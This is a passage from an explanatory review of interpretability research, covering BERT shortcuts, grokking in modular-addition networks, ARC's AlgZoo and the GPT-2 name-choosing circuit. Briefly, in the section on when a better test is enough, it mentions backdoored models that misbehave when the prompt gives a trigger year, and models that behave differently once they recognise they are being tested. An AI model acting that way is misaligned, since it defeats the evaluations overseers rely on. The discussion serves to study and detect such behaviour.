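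Barez and colleagues cite this experiment for the claim that even one copy can inflate performance beyond what clean training could achieve. The claim is true of loss, which is lower when a model gives the reference solutions a higher probability. With one copy, almost all the models reached a lower loss than Schaeffer and colleagues estimated for unlimited computing power and clean data. The claim is not true of accuracy, which most published scores report. The experiment also does not show how memorised answers combine with real ability in a large model, because its largest model had 344 million parameters and could solve almost no new problems. Larger models do show signs of inflated scores. *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) cites a 2024 study in which Zhang and colleagues found that models did better on public mathematics tests than on equivalent problems kept private.

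Saturation means that models have reached the top of a test's scale. The network that won the ImageNet image-recognition contest in 2012 left the correct label out of its five best guesses for 16.4 per cent of the pictures. *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?* (Wichmann and Geirhos, 2023) reports that by 2023 the best networks failed on less than 1 per cent, which leaves few pictures to tell one network from another. Saturation makes different rules harder to distinguish, but models with different rules can also get equal scores without it, as the BERT models did at 84 per cent, well below the top of the scale.

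Shortcuts also occur in agents, which are models that can use tools. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) reports an experiment in which researchers planted a cue, such as an arbitrary marker, among factual training questions that called for a web search. The agent then made many more needless searches on mathematics problems that contained the cue. Cues that hinted at writing code, planted among mathematics problems, had almost no such effect on factual questions. The training data alone therefore doesn't show which of the possible shortcuts a model has learned.

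### What looking inside BERT added

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen exposed the shortcut with HANS, a better behavioural test, without examining any activations. Their result is a counterexample to Barez and colleagues, who conclude from the existence of shortcuts that only examining a model's internals can show whether it is robust or brittle before it fails in use. If one of two models is more brittle, their outputs must differ on some inputs, and a test that includes those inputs can tell them apart.

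Bhaskar, Friedman and Chen (2024) later found differences within a single model that HANS alone could not reveal. In *The Heuristic Core*, they trained BERT on MNLI and searched for smaller networks inside it by ablating attention heads. They ran the search 12 times with half of the model's parts removed. All the resulting networks stayed within about 3 points of the full model on MNLI, but their accuracy on one type of HANS sentence ranged from 4 to 50 per cent.

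The researchers considered whether BERT contained separate networks for the shortcut and for a better rule, but they found the same nine attention heads in every smaller network, including those that failed HANS completely. Four of the nine attended to words that occur in both premise and hypothesis, as one would expect of heads that detect word overlap.

Removing these heads did not cure the shortcut. When Bhaskar and colleagues ablated three of them in the full model, its MNLI score fell only from 83.3 to 80.4 per cent, but its accuracy on sentences with subject and object swapped fell from 86.7 to 3.6 per cent. The parts of the model that handled these sentences correctly evidently depended on the same heads that supplied the shortcut. Testing on HANS could measure the drop in accuracy afterwards, but it could not have shown which heads the correct answers depended on. The researchers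 found similar patterns in two other small models and urged caution about applying the result to much larger ones.

### When a better test is enough

A better behavioural test is enough when someone can state the rival rule, produce inputs on which it disagrees with the right rule, and say what the right answers are. Word overlap met these conditions, because the shortcut can be stated in one sentence, templates can generate any number of examples, and the right answers follow from ordinary grammar. Such a test also works on a model whose weights are secret.

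Software can now help name the patterns a classifier relies on. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) had a language model read training examples without their labels and propose superficial patterns as short pieces of code. Their program kept the patterns that were statistically linked to a label. A language model then edited sentences to remove each pattern while preserving the relation between premise and hypothesis, and the program measured how far the classifier's prediction moved. The method rediscovered the word-overlap shortcut in BERT without a human suggesting it. It also found that RoBERTa, a related model, did not rely on some patterns that BERT used, although both were trained on the same data. This evidence is causal, but the method changes only the input, so it shows what a model responds to and not which internal parts are responsible.

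The approach still depends on the proposed patterns. Hubinger and colleagues' secure-code models misbehaved when the prompt gave the year as 2024, and someone who did not suspect that the date mattered would have had little reason to vary it. Testing every combination is impractical, because 30 yes-or-no properties of a prompt already allow more than a billion. A model may also behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested.

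In such cases, a researcher might learn which test to write by examining the model's internals. Finding heads that match repeated words would point to word overlap, even if the researcher had never thought of it. Bhaskar and colleagues did not show this, because they already had HANS when they began.

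## Small arithmetic networks worked out from their weights

Bhaskar and colleagues identified attention heads that BERT's correct answers depend on, but they did not trace every step from sentence to answer. For a few very small networks, researchers have come much closer to a complete explanation. The best-known of these networks adds numbers modulo 113. This is ordinary addition except that counting restarts at 0 after 112, so 100 + 20 gives 7.

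Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a transformer with one layer, four attention heads and 512 neurons on this task. The network takes two numbers followed by an equals sign and scores each of the 113 possible answers. The answer with the highest score is its prediction. The researchers trained it on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers and tested it on all the others.

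### Grokking

The network soon memorised the training sums and got every one right, but its accuracy on new test sums stayed low. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its test accuracy rose steeply to nearly 100 per cent. Power and colleagues had first reported this pattern, which researchers call grokking, in 2022.

The networks that Nanda and colleagues trained grokked only with weight decay, a training rule that steadily shrinks the weights, or with some other pressure against complicated solutions. When the networks had enough training data, errors on training and test sums fell together, without a delay. *Fourier Circuits in Neural Networks and Transformers* (2024) extended the task to sums of up to five numbers. Grokking still occurred, but it weakened as the number of inputs grew.

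### Addition as rotation

The trained network adds numbers much as a person adds hours on a clock. It represents each number as an angle on a circle, adds the two angles and converts the resulting position into the answer. A total of more than one full turn wraps around to a smaller number, as addition modulo 113 requires.

Let $p$ be the modulus and $k$ a frequency, meaning the number of times the numbers from 0 to $p-1$ wind round the circle. At frequency $k$, the number $n$ sits at the angle $\theta_n = 2\pi kn/p$. For inputs $a$ and $b$, the calculation has four steps.

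1. The table that turns tokens into lists of numbers supplies $\cos\theta_a$ and $\sin\theta_a$, and the same for $b$.
2. The attention heads and the MLP combine these values according to two identities from school trigonometry:

$$\cos(\theta_a + \theta_b) = \cos\theta_a \cos\theta_b - \sin\theta_a \sin\theta_b$$

$$\sin(\theta_a + \theta_b) = \sin\theta_a \cos\theta_b + \cos\theta_a \sin\theta_b$$

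3. For each possible answer $c$, the final multiplication applies a third identity:

$$\cos(\theta_a + \theta_b - \theta_c) = \cos(\theta_a + \theta_b)\cos\theta_c + \sin(\theta_a + \theta_b)\sin\theta_c$$

4. The network adds up the results for a few frequencies, giving each a weight $\alpha_k$:

$$\text{score}(c) = \sum_k \alpha_k \cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi k(a+b-c)}{p}\right)$$

A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when the angle is a whole number of turns. Because $p$ is prime, this happens only when $c$ is the right answer.

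Take $p = 7$, $a = 3$ and $b = 5$. The ordinary sum is 8, so the right answer is 1. At frequency 1, the number 3 has cosine −0.90 and sine 0.43, and the number 5 has cosine −0.22 and sine −0.97. The identities in step 2 give

$$(-0.90)(-0.22) - (0.43)(-0.97) \approx 0.62$$

$$(0.43)(-0.22) + (-0.90)(-0.97) \approx 0.78$$

These are the cosine and sine of the number 1, because 8 and 1 fall at the same point on a circle with seven positions. The table shows each answer's score at three frequencies, and the total when each frequency has a weight of 1.

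| Answer $c$ | $k=1$ | $k=2$ | $k=3$ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.50 |
| **1** | **1.00** | **1.00** | **1.00** | **3.00** |
| 2 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.50 |
| 3 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.50 |
| 4 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.50 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.50 |
| 6 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.50 |

With one frequency, the right answer scores highest, but only by 0.38. With three, the margin is 3.5, because the waves all peak at the right answer and cancel elsewhere. Extra frequencies matter much more when $p$ is 113, because a single frequency would put the right answer only 0.0015 ahead of the best wrong one. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If it weighted them equally, the right answer would score 5 and an answer one too high would score about −2.

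### Evidence from the weights and from ablation

Nanda and colleagues found the algorithm by applying a Fourier transform, which splits a pattern into waves of different frequencies, to the network's weights and activations. Of 56 possible frequencies, only six were noticeably present in the table for the input numbers, and later parts of the network used five of them. The weights that turn neuron activations into scores consisted almost entirely of sines and cosines at those five frequencies. The values that step 2 predicts explained 93 to 98 per cent of the variation in the activations along the matching directions.

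All this evidence comes from inspecting the network. To check that the network uses the five frequencies, the researchers ablated, or removed, parts of its scores. Removing any one of the five clearly raised the loss, where lower is better, and removing all five reduced performance to chance. Removing everything except the five improved the network slightly, cutting an already tiny loss by 70 per cent.

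The researchers also tested the intermediate steps. They replaced the activations of 433 neurons with values calculated from simple formulas in sines and cosines, and accuracy did not change. The explanation is therefore partly faithful in the stronger sense that Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe, in which both the steps and the answers match the network's. But the other 79 neurons fit the formulas less well, and the equation for the scores leaves about 5 per cent of their variation unexplained.

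### Progress before the jump

Once Nanda and colleagues knew the five frequencies, they could look back through the training run for them. They defined two progress measures, quantities that track how far a network has got towards its final mechanism.

- **Restricted loss** is the loss when only the five frequencies remain in the scores. It falls as the addition mechanism improves.
- **Excluded loss** is the loss on the training sums when only the five frequencies are missing. Memorised answers are spread across many frequencies, so losing five hardly affects them. Excluded loss therefore rises when the network stops relying on memory and starts relying on the mechanism.

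For the first 1,400 passes through the data, the network memorised the training examples, and excluded loss fell together with the ordinary training loss. Between 1,400 and 9,400 passes, the network built the addition mechanism. Excluded loss rose and restricted loss began to fall, while the ordinary training and test losses stayed flat. Between 9,400 and 14,000 passes, weight decay removed the memorised solution and the test loss suddenly dropped.

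A network saved after 2,000 passes and one saved after 9,000 would thus have had similar test results, although the later one already contained most of the mechanism. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, attribute this to noise from the memorised solution, which drowned out the mechanism's answers. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) also treats grokking as a competition between a circuit that memorises and one that generalises.

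The progress measures could not have warned of the jump, however, because the researchers had to examine the finished network to find out which five frequencies to track. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that they had no general way to predict when a jump would come. Knowing the algorithm may be more useful for designing new networks. *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking* (2026) describes changes to the architecture that leave a network fewer ways to memorise sums, with the aim of eliminating the delay.

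### The Clock and the Pizza

Another network can get every sum right without using this algorithm. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained small transformers to add modulo 59. One had ordinary attention and used the method that Nanda and colleagues found, which Zhong and colleagues call the Clock. In another, they fixed the attention so that it always weighted every position equally.

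Fixing the attention matters because the identities in step 2 multiply a value from $a$ by a value from $b$. Attention can do this because it multiplies values by weights that depend on the input. A network with fixed attention can only add the two lists of numbers and pass the result to the MLP.

It can still find the answer by taking the point halfway between the two numbers on the circle. All pairs with the same sum have halfway points on one straight line through the centre. The lines for different sums divide the disc into slices, so the network only has to work out which slice the halfway point is in. Zhong and colleagues call this method the Pizza. It needs absolute values where the Clock needs multiplication, and an MLP can easily produce those. At frequency $k$, the scores are approximately

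$$\text{score}_{\text{Pizza}}(c) = \left|\cos\!\left(\frac{\pi k(a-b)}{p}\right)\right| \cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi k(a+b-c)}{p}\right)$$

The first factor measures how far the halfway point lies from the centre, and it is small when the two numbers are on nearly opposite sides of the circle. The second factor is the Clock's score. With $p = 7$ and $k = 1$, the pairs (0, 1), (3, 5) and (2, 6) all have the answer 1. The Clock gives that answer a score of 1 for all three pairs, while the Pizza gives it 0.90, 0.62 and 0.22 respectively. Other frequencies compensate for the low scores. At $k = 2$, for example, the pair (2, 6) scores 0.90.

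Zhong and colleagues confirmed the difference by keeping only one circle in each network's table of input numbers. The fixed-attention network's accuracy fell to 32.8 per cent overall and to zero at particular values of $a-b$. The ordinary transformer also made errors, but they did not depend on $a-b$. With one circle left, the Pizza formula explained about 99 per cent of the variation in the fixed-attention network's scores, compared with about 75 per cent for the Clock formula.

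They also measured how each network's scores would respond to small changes in the lists for $a$ and $b$. The Pizza adds the two lists first, so the same small change to either list should have the same effect. The two responses were 99 per cent similar in the fixed-attention network but only 33 per cent similar in the ordinary transformer.

Both intact networks answer all 3,481 possible sums correctly, so no question can separate them the way HANS separated the BERT models, which answered some questions differently. Someone with access to the full scores might still notice the Pizza's pattern by sorting them by $a-b$, without looking inside the network. The method a network uses doesn't matter to someone who only wants sums, but it does matter to someone who plans to compress the network or add noise to it, because the Pizza is easily disturbed when the two numbers are nearly opposite.

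Zhong and colleagues gradually varied the mix of fixed and ordinary attention and found a fairly sharp boundary between the two methods. Networks with little ordinary attention used the Pizza, and networks with more used the Clock. Wider networks switched to the Clock only at higher levels of ordinary attention.

Many networks apparently used neither algorithm. By Zhong and colleagues' strict criterion, only 34 per cent of the one-layer transformers arranged the numbers in circles, as did 6 to 12 per cent of networks with two to four layers. Some arranged the numbers along a line or a three-dimensional curve, and Zhong and colleagues left the detailed analysis of these networks to later work. Nanda and colleagues' explanation can be correct for the network they studied but wrong for another that performs the same task with the same perfect accuracy.

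Similar mathematics can appear in a very different kind of network. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) describes a diffusion model, a type of image generator, that learned to add numbers shown as pictures. The model also grokked, and it used trigonometric identities to combine periodic features.

### AlgZoo and the comparison with sampling

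Nanda and colleagues judged their explanation by how well it fitted the network and held up under ablation. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), an AI safety research organisation, proposes a stricter standard. ARC's *AlgZoo*, released in January 2026, is a collection of networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters (learned numbers) that perform simple tasks, such as finding the position of the second-largest number in a sequence. ARC considers such a network explained when someone can calculate its accuracy from its weights.

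Researchers usually estimate a network's accuracy by sampling, which means running it on random inputs and counting the right answers. ARC calls its alternative a mechanistic estimate, which a researcher or program deduces from the network's structure. To compare the two methods, ARC gives them the same amount of computing and checks which comes closer to the true accuracy on average across many versions of a network, since a single estimate could be close by luck.

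This comparison is useful for AlgZoo because its inputs are sequences of real numbers, and nobody can test them all. It would not mean much for addition modulo 113, which has only 12,769 sums to check.

ARC also uses a measure called surprise accounting, which adds up the coincidences that an explanation relies on or leaves unexplained. If a check could easily have gone either way, its result adds one bit of surprise. If two numbers agree to within one part in 2,048, that adds 11 bits, because 2,048 is $2^{11}$. ARC considers a network fully understood when the total is no larger than the number of bits of selection that training used to pick its weights.

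The smallest network that ARC describes in detail has two neurons. It takes two numbers in turn and should give the position of the smaller one. ARC built a perfect version by hand. After both inputs, one neuron holds $x_1 - x_0$ and the other holds $x_0 - x_1$, with negative results replaced by zero. For the inputs 3 and 5, the neurons hold 2 and 0. The output weights turn these into a score of 2 for the first position and −2 for the second, so the network correctly picks the 3.

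The trained version does nearly the same, but for some inputs it multiplies the two numbers by amounts that differ by about one part in 2,048, so it can go wrong when the inputs are almost equal. ARC used this mismatch to calculate an error rate of about 1 in 13,000, very close to the measured rate. Sampling would have needed tens of thousands of inputs to estimate the rate as accurately. The total surprise was about 40 bits, which ARC thinks plausibly matches the amount of selection in training.

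| Network | Parameters | Accuracy | Explanation in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 neurons, 2 numbers | 10 | 99.99% | Complete, and far cheaper than sampling |
| 4 neurons, 3 numbers | 32 | 98.5% | "More-or-less" complete, and about as efficient as sampling |
| 16 neurons, 10 numbers | 432 | 95.3% | Partial, with no adequate estimate of accuracy |

ARC explained the smallest network by checking each kind of input separately. The number of cases grows exponentially with sequence length, so ARC used approximate symmetries to reduce the number of cases for the 32-parameter network. The 432-parameter network has far too many cases to check them all.

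ARC looked for features there instead. One neuron holds roughly the largest number so far, excluding the most recent. Others help calculate the largest number with one position left out. This helps find the second-largest number, which is the largest remaining when the largest is left out. ARC used this idea to build a 22-neuron network by hand, with 99 per cent accuracy.

The hand-built network shows that the method would work, but the trained network may use a different one, as the Pizza networks did. ARC could not match most of the trained network's neurons to those of the hand-built one, and 11 of the 16 remained unexplained. Most of those 11 were densely connected, and small errors in the approximations added up. For most of the larger networks in AlgZoo, ARC would consider it a major breakthrough to produce an estimate as good as one from sampling.

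An advantage of ARC's standard is that an explanation cannot meet it just by being plausible. An explanation that ignores half the neurons, or the small errors in its own formulas, will give a poor estimate of the network's accuracy. But the standard also excludes some useful knowledge. Someone who knows which neuron tracks the largest number can predict what will happen if that neuron is ablated, even without an estimate of the whole network's accuracy.

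A good estimate also doesn't require a person to understand the network. ARC's *Competing with sampling* contrasts the partial, human understanding that most interpretability research seeks with a full understanding that an algorithm can use. ARC therefore describes its approach as ambitious and mechanistic, but perhaps not as interpretability.

### Networks before training

ARC has since beaten sampling on much larger networks, though only on ones with random weights. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that starts with the distribution of the inputs and works out the approximate distribution of the activations layer by layer, without ever running the network on an input. It tracks the activations' averages, how they vary together and, for greater precision, how they depart from a bell curve.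 On networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, it sometimes needed less than a hundredth of the arithmetic that sampling needed for the same precision.

The method does particularly well on rare events. If an output occurs once in a million inputs, 10,000 samples will probably miss it. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports that the method, using about as much arithmetic as $N$ samples require, sometimes estimated probabilities a hundred times smaller than $1/N$ to within 30 per cent. ARC hopes that such estimates could eventually reveal dangerous behaviour that never appears in tests or during training.

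Training undermines the method's assumptions. The activations in a random network stay close to a bell curve, so a few corrections are enough. Training can make particular departures from that curve important, and the method would need a way to identify which ones to track. AIcrowd, a company that ran a contest with ARC in 2026 to improve these estimates on random networks, describes methods for trained networks as the ultimate goal and "remarkably hard".

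### From toy tasks to large models

The addition network is good evidence that ordinary training can produce a mechanism that people can write down in a few equations and confirm by intervention. But the conditions were unusually favourable. The network had one task and one circuit, the researchers could check every possible input, and mathematicians had known the relevant identities for centuries. Nanda and colleagues note that their analysis took much manual work, that their progress measures apply only to small networks on this task, and that larger models use more and bigger circuits for much harder problems.

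The algorithm may not carry over to other models. The multi-layer networks that Zhong and colleagues trained were less likely to use circles than their one-layer networks. Claude 3.5 Haiku, a large language model, adds two-digit numbers along parallel paths, one that estimates the sum and one that computes its last digit. Researchers would therefore have to test each model to find out whether it uses the Clock.

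ARC argues that fully understanding the small AlgZoo networks it could not explain is practically a prerequisite for fully understanding a large language model, because large language models can easily do the same tasks. The argument is strong if full understanding means accounting for everything a model can do. It is weaker as a prediction about any one mechanism, because a large model may solve a task differently, and possibly more tidily, than a network with only 16 neurons for the whole task.

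## A circuit for choosing a name in GPT-2

Each network in AlgZoo does one task. GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, has about 124 million parameters and learned from ordinary web text, so the parts it uses for one task are mixed in with the parts it uses for thousands of others. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) traced how the model performs one of those tasks, and the circuit it described became the field's standard example.

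The task is indirect object identification. The model should continue "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". A person could solve it by listing the names, crossing out the one that occurs twice and answering with the other. Wang and colleagues generated such prompts from 15 templates, filling in names, places and objects at random.

They measured performance by the difference between the scores that the model gives the two names before it converts scores into probabilities:

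$$d = \text{score}(\text{Mary}) - \text{score}(\text{John})$$

A difference of $d$ makes "Mary" $e^d$ times as probable as "John". The difference averaged 3.56 over 100,000 prompts, or a factor of about 35, and the model gave the correct name a higher probability than the other name 99.3 per cent of the time. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of only about 80 per cent for GPT-2 small on the task, probably because the paper counts an answer as correct only when the correct name is more probable than every other token.

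### Seven groups of attention heads

The circuit contains 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, in seven groups. The table describes what each group does in the example.

| Group | Heads | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | 2 | At "went", record that the token before it was "John" |
| Duplicate-token heads | 3 | At the second "John", attend to the first and pass on its position |
| Induction heads | 4 | At the second "John", attend to "went" and also signal that the name is a repeat |
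| S-inhibition heads (S for subject) | 4 | At "to", pick up this signal and turn the name movers' attention away from "John" |
| Name movers | 3 | At "to", attend mostly to "Mary" and raise its score |
| Negative name movers | 2 | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
| Backup name movers | 8 | Copy the name when the regular name movers are missing |

Wang and colleagues found the groups by working backwards from the output. They first looked for heads that directly affect the final scores, then for heads that affect those heads, and so on. At each step they used path patching, which replaces what one head sends to a chosen target while keeping the other heads fixed, so the change cannot reach the target through them.

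They then checked what the heads do. The name movers gave the right name 59 per cent of their attention on average. When the researchers simulated a name mover attending to a single name, that name was among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95 per cent of the time, compared with less than 20 per cent for an average head. The purpose of the negative name movers is less clear, but Wang and colleagues speculated that they make the model less confident, which would limit its losses when it is wrong.

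The circuit is now so well known that it makes a poor test for AI agents that search for circuits, because an agent that appears to discover it may be recalling it from its training data. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) reproduces a description by GPT-5 that gets several of the main groups right, although the description credits the work to Anthropic instead of Redwood Research and UC Berkeley.

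### Activation patching, step by step

Activation patching tests whether a part of a model carries the information that distinguishes two prompts. The experiment below applies it to the four S-inhibition heads. The clean and patched numbers are averages Wang and colleagues measured over many prompts of this form. The corrupted number follows from symmetry, because the names have swapped roles.

1. **Clean run.** The model reads "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The difference between the scores of "Mary" and "John" is 3.55.
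2. **Corrupted run.** The model reads the same text with one word changed: "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to". The right answer is now "John", and the difference is about −3.55. The researcher saves the outputs of the four heads.
3. **Patched run.** The model reads the clean prompt again, but the researcher replaces the outputs of the four heads with the saved ones and lets the model recompute everything that depends on them. The difference is −3.16.

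The share of the total change that the four heads account for is

$$\frac{d_{\text{clean}} - d_{\text{patched}}}{d_{\text{clean}} - d_{\text{corrupted}}} = \frac{3.55 - (-3.16)}{3.55 - (-3.55)} \approx 0.95$$

Changing the four heads thus reverses the model's answer almost as completely as changing the word does. A researcher can also patch in the other direction, copying clean activations into the corrupted run to see whether they restore the original answer.

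Different corrupted prompts can show what information the heads carry. The S-inhibition heads might pass the name movers information about which name or which position in the text to avoid. Wang and colleagues distinguished these possibilities by taking the heads' outputs from prompts that changed the name, the position or both.

| Prompt that supplies the patched outputs | Repeated name | Where it first occurs | Difference after patching |
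|---|---|---|---|
| When Mary and John went…, John gave… (no change) | John | Fourth word | 3.55 |
| When John and Mary went…, Mary gave… | Mary | Fourth word | 1.77 |
| When John and Mary went…, John gave… | John | Second word | −0.99 |
| When Mary and John went…, Mary gave… | Mary | Second word | −3.16 |

In the third row, the right answer is "Mary" in both the clean prompt and the prompt that supplies the outputs, but the patched model prefers "John". The heads pass on a pointer to the second word, where the clean prompt has "Mary", so the name movers avoid "Mary" instead of "John". Both kinds of information matter, but position matters more. Adding text in front of the sentence left the difference almost unchanged (3.57 compared with 3.56), so the pointer probably encodes a distance between words rather than a fixed place in the text.

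Wang and colleagues also used their explanation to design prompts that would make the model fail. If the model finds the answer by detecting a repeated name, it should make more mistakes when both names occur twice. They tried passages that introduce John and Mary, mention Mary again in a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", and then break off just before naming the person to whom John gives a bottle of milk. The model rated the wrong name as more likely 23 per cent of the time, up from 0.7 per cent. The extra length did not cause the errors, since adding a sentence about John instead lowered the error rate to 0.4 per cent. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that someone could have thought of these prompts without knowing the circuit. They also could not fully explain the errors, because some heads attended to the second "Mary" in ways they had not analysed.

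### Self-repair

Wang and colleagues expected the model to fail when they ablated all three name movers, but the score difference fell by only 5 per cent. Other heads had changed their behaviour to make up for the missing ones, and the researchers named the eight most influential of these backup name movers. One of the negative name movers even began to raise the right name's score. This was the first known case of self-repair, in which other parts of a network compensate for an ablated one.

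Some of this compensation, called self-repair, comes from the negative name movers. These heads lower the score of a name that earlier heads have promoted, so they have less to suppress once the name movers are removed. *Copy Suppression* (2023) attributes 39 per cent of the self-repair in this circuit to the two negative heads.

The original study suggested that the cause might be dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network so that it learns not to depend on any one of them. However, *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) found self-repair in language models trained without dropout. Self-repair also occurs outside artificial tasks. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) reports that on a million tokens of general text, a model with about a billion parameters compensated, though imperfectly, for the loss of many of its later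 attention heads.

Self-repair makes ablation results harder to interpret. Suppose a head adds 2 points to the score of "Mary", and other heads make up 1.5 points when a researcher ablates it. The score then drops by only 0.5, so the head looks a quarter as important as it was in the intact model. A small drop may therefore mean either that a part does little or that the model has a substitute for it.

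### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

The backup heads also showed that a circuit can reproduce the model's behaviour and still leave out parts that the model could use. Wang and colleagues therefore proposed three criteria for judging a circuit. Let $M$ be the full model and $C$ the circuit. To run the circuit alone, they ablated every attention head outside it. They replaced each head's output with its average over prompts that name three different people, such as "When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi bought flowers for". This average keeps the information that a name should come next but removes any information about which one. For any set of parts $A$, let

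$$F(A) = \mathbb{E}_X\big[\text{score}_A(\text{right name}) - \text{score}_A(\text{other name})\big]$$

be the average score difference over prompts $X$ when only the parts in $A$ keep their normal activations.

- **Faithfulness** requires $|F(M) - F(C)|$ to be small. The gap was 0.46, or 13 per cent of the model's 3.56, so the circuit recovered 87 per cent of the model's performance.
- **Completeness** requires the circuit and the model to stay similar when both lose the same parts. For every set of parts $K$ in the circuit, $|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$ should be small, where $C \setminus K$ means $C$ without $K$.
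- **Minimality** requires every part $v$ of the circuit to matter in at least one situation. For each $v$ there should be some set $K$ of other parts for which $|F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})) - F(C \setminus K)|$ is large. Every head reached at least 1 per cent of the original score difference, which is a low bar.

Completeness matters because a circuit can be faithful and still leave out part of the mechanism. Suppose a model has two identical routes to the answer, either of which is enough to produce a difference of 3.5. A circuit that contains only the first route is perfectly faithful. But if a researcher removes that route from both the circuit and the model, the circuit's difference falls to 0 while the model's stays at 3.5.

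The name-choosing circuit passed this test when Wang and colleagues removed random sets of heads or whole groups, but failed when they used a search program to choose heads that would make the gap as large as possible. The worst gap was 3.09, nearly as large as the model's whole score difference. The sets found by the search mixed heads from several groups and had no obvious interpretation.

A worse circuit scored better on faithfulness. Wang and colleagues also tested a simple version with about half as many heads and no negative or backup name movers. Its gap was only 0.1, compared with 0.46 for the full circuit, but removing random heads or whole groups of heads was enough to show that it was incomplete. The search program found similarly large gaps in both circuits.

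The circuit also leaves out part of the computation, because it describes only attention heads. The researchers left the MLPs intact in every experiment. Ablating any single MLP except the first did little harm, but ablating all the MLPs after the first left the model unable to do the task.

### Faithfulness as an average

The 87 per cent figure compares two averages, so errors in opposite directions can cancel. If the model's score difference is 3 on each of two prompts and the circuit's is 6 on one and 0 on the other, both average 3, and the circuit counts as perfectly faithful even though it is wrong on both prompts.

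Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, found that the percentage recovered by the name-choosing circuit varied widely from prompt to prompt, reaching tens of thousands on a few. The overall score also depended on whether they averaged before or after computing percentages. Suppose the model's differences on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 2. Averaging first gives 2.5 for each, and so a faithfulness of 100 per cent. Computing a percentage for each prompt first gives 75 and 200, which average 137.5. Wang and colleagues averaged first, and computing the percentages first gives substantially higher scores for their circuit too.

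The result also depended on how the researchers ablated the rest of the model:

- **Heads or connections.** A researcher can ablate a whole head, or only the connections that the circuit leaves out. Ablating connections gave substantially higher faithfulness.
- **Average or sample.** Replacing activations with those from another prompt gave lower faithfulness than replacing them with an average, although the difference was statistically clear only when ablating whole heads.
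- **Positions.** The circuit specifies where in the text each head acts. Ignoring this and treating every position alike gave lower faithfulness.

Wang and colleagues described their circuit in terms of connections at particular positions but tested it by ablating heads. Miller and colleagues ablated connections at those positions, which best matches the description, and the typical result was well above 100 per cent. Taken literally, this means the circuit's output favoured the right name more strongly than the model's did. Miller and colleagues think Wang and colleagues might have found a different circuit with a different test.

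They compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had used exactly the same method. They think there is often no single correct choice, because "the ablation partly determines the task". Setting activations to zero deletes the information that a name should come next, so a circuit that passes this test must include the components that work this out. Replacing activations with averages supplies that information, so the circuit doesn't need those components. Because the two tests require different circuits, researchers have to decide which question they want to answer.

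Averages also hide the worst cases. uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, looked for prompts on which a circuit differs most from the full model. They compared the probabilities that the model and the circuit gave to every token $t$, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

$$D = \sum_t P_M(t)\, \ln \frac{P_M(t)}{P_C(t)}$$

The divergence is zero when the two sets of probabilities match. If the model gives a token a probability of 1 and the circuit gives it 1 in 1,000, the divergence is about 6.9.

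The researchers tested a million pairs of prompts, with the second prompt in each pair supplying the replacement activations. For the name-choosing circuit, the average divergence was 5.15 and the largest was 14.64. A divergence of 14.64 would result if the model were certain of a token that the circuit gave a probability of about 1 in 2 million. Many of the prompts with the highest divergence involved a romantic object, either a kiss or a necklace. Parts of the model outside the circuit may become active in such contexts, but the researchers had not located them. Their prompts also used only eight different objects.

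This test was harsher than the original because it counted every token instead of two names, and the replacement activations could come from a sentence about a different place and object. But not every circuit did badly. The same researchers tested a GPT-2 circuit that completes sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to 17" with a later year. Its largest divergence was 5.31, and even in its ten worst cases its top answer matched the model's.

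### Causal scrubbing

Wang and colleagues' three criteria test which heads belong to the circuit, but they don't directly test what each head is supposed to do. Causal scrubbing, which Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, in *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*, introduced in 2022, tests both. An explanation of a network implies that certain activations are interchangeable. The method swaps them and checks whether the model's behaviour survives. It makes two demands:

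1. If the explanation treats two activations as meaning the same thing, swapping one for the other should make no difference.
2. If the explanation treats a part as irrelevant, replacing its activation with any value that occurs on ordinary data should make no difference.

According to the explanation of the name-choosing circuit, the duplicate-token and induction heads pass on the position of the first "John", not the name itself. If so, their outputs on "When Anna and Peter went to the store, Peter gave a drink to" should work equally well in the sentence about Mary and John. Wang and colleagues tested this for these heads. Outputs from prompts with other names in the same positions changed the score difference very little, while outputs with altered position information reduced it almost as much as patching the S-inhibition heads themselves. Causal scrubbing applies the same kind of test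 to every part of the explanation.

The second demand is stricter than the usual ablation, which replaces activations with their average. The average is a single value, while activations from random inputs vary. If a supposedly irrelevant head affects the answer on some inputs, that variation is likely to disturb the answer.

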